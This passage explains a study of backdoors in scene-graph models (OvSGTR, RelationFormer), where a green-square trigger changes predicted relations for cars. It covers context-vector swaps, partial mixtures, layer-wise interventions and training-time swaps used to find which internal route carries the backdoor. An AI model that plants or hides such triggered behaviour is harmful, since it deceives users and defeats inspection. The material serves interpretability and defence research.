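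Such a state can be harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but it can also activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. Grant and colleagues show that the model may then give the answer a researcher expected, but through a pathway it never uses naturally.

This probably isn't a serious problem here, for two reasons. First, the two pictures are identical except for a small square, so if the square hardly changes the object vectors, the mixture is almost the same as the state in the ordinary clean run. Second, the swap doesn't seem to have broken the models, because their accuracy didn't fall. In the "lying on" experiments, the share of correct relations found in triggered pictures, excluding relations to cars, rose from 16.6% to 18.4% in OvSGTR and from 28.1% to 28.7% in RelationFormer.

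That check leaves out the relations the attacker wanted to change. Chang and colleagues don't report whether the models went back to predicting the correct relations for cars in triggered pictures, so the evidence that the attack stopped is stronger than the evidence that normal behaviour returned.

### Partial swaps and single layers

Instead of replacing the context vector completely, the researchers also mixed the two versions in different proportions:

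$$r_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,r^{\text{trigger}}+\alpha\,r^{\text{clean}}$$

At $\alpha=0$ the model has the original triggered vector, and at $\alpha=1$ the swap is complete. As $\alpha$ increased, net success fell steadily in all three models, and accuracy on the other relations generally improved. We would not expect such a regular pattern if the swap worked only by causing an abrupt failure.

The steady decline is consistent with an abrupt flip in each picture. Suppose that the attacker's relation beats the correct one by 3 points with the triggered vector and loses by 2 with the clean one. If the score changes in a straight line, its lead is $3-5\alpha$, and the answer flips when $\alpha$ passes 0.6. Other pictures would flip at other values, so the average over many pictures would fall smoothly.

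Grant and colleagues' warning applies more strongly to these mixtures than to the complete swap. If natural context vectors form one cluster when the trigger is present and another when it is absent, a half-and-half mixture may fall between them. The model's response to that mixture shows how its later parts treat an artificial vector, which may not resemble anything the model does with a real picture.

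For RelationFormer, Chang and colleagues also extended the swap one layer at a time. The attack weakened most when the swap reached the fifth layer, where the relation token gave 15.3% of its attention to the square. This makes sense because, if the swap stops at the fourth layer, the token can pick up information from the square again in the fifth. The one remaining layer gives the square hardly any attention.

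The layer-wise swap and the attention shares both point to the same layer. This agreement is the study's best support for treating the attention map as evidence of how the backdoor works, because the swap changes the model's internal state and records the effect on its answers. But the researchers report attention shares for only two of RelationFormer's six layers, so it isn't known whether attention to the square was also high in earlier layers, where swapping had less effect.

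### Training without the context route

The swaps so far show what a trained model uses, but not whether it could have learned the same backdoor another way. Chang and colleagues tested this by making the swap during training as well. Whenever a training picture contained the green square, the model received the context vector from the clean version of that picture, so it could learn the backdoor only through the object vectors. With a similar aim, Ye and colleagues froze one part of a screen agent to see whether the other could learn the backdoor alone.

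The three models responded differently:

- In the open-vocabulary OvSGTR, net success fell almost to zero, and accuracy on ordinary pictures also dropped considerably.
- The closed-set OvSGTR still learned the attack, but its accuracy suffered badly. Another version with about the same net success, trained without the swap, kept much more of its accuracy.
- RelationFormer learned the attack about as well as before and stayed about as accurate. Some of its scores even improved.

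RelationFormer's context vector therefore carried the backdoor in the original attack, but it was not the only possible route. This is consistent with the earlier swap, in which net success fell from 43.8 to 1.0, because the first model had learned to depend on the context vector. The second model could not use the vector during training and learned another route.

The difference between the models may come from their design. Chang and colleagues speculate that OvSGTR's object vectors can't easily carry the trigger without disrupting normal predictions, because the model combines image and language features at so many points. OvSGTR also keeps its image backbone and text encoder frozen, so fewer of its parts can learn a new route. Freezing can't be the whole explanation, since the closed-set version has the same frozen parts and still learned the attack.

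RelationFormer is also less dependent on its relation token. When Shit and colleagues trained it without one, the share of correct relations among its top 100 statements fell only from 31.3% to 29.4%. The object tokens get information directly from the image and from one another, so the model can predict most relations from them without a separate context vector.

The training-time swap may not have completely blocked the context route. RelationFormer's relation token and object tokens exchange information in every layer, but the swap replaces only the context vector used for the final prediction. The relation token could still have picked up information about the green square and passed it to the object tokens before the swap. Masking the square from the relation token in every layer would rule this out.

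A heatmap would depend on which of these routes RelationFormer used. If the relation token still attended to the square first, its map might look much as it did before. If the object tokens attended to the square directly, the relation token's map could be dark there in every layer even though the backdoor worked, and researchers would have to look for the trigger in the maps of 200 object tokens.
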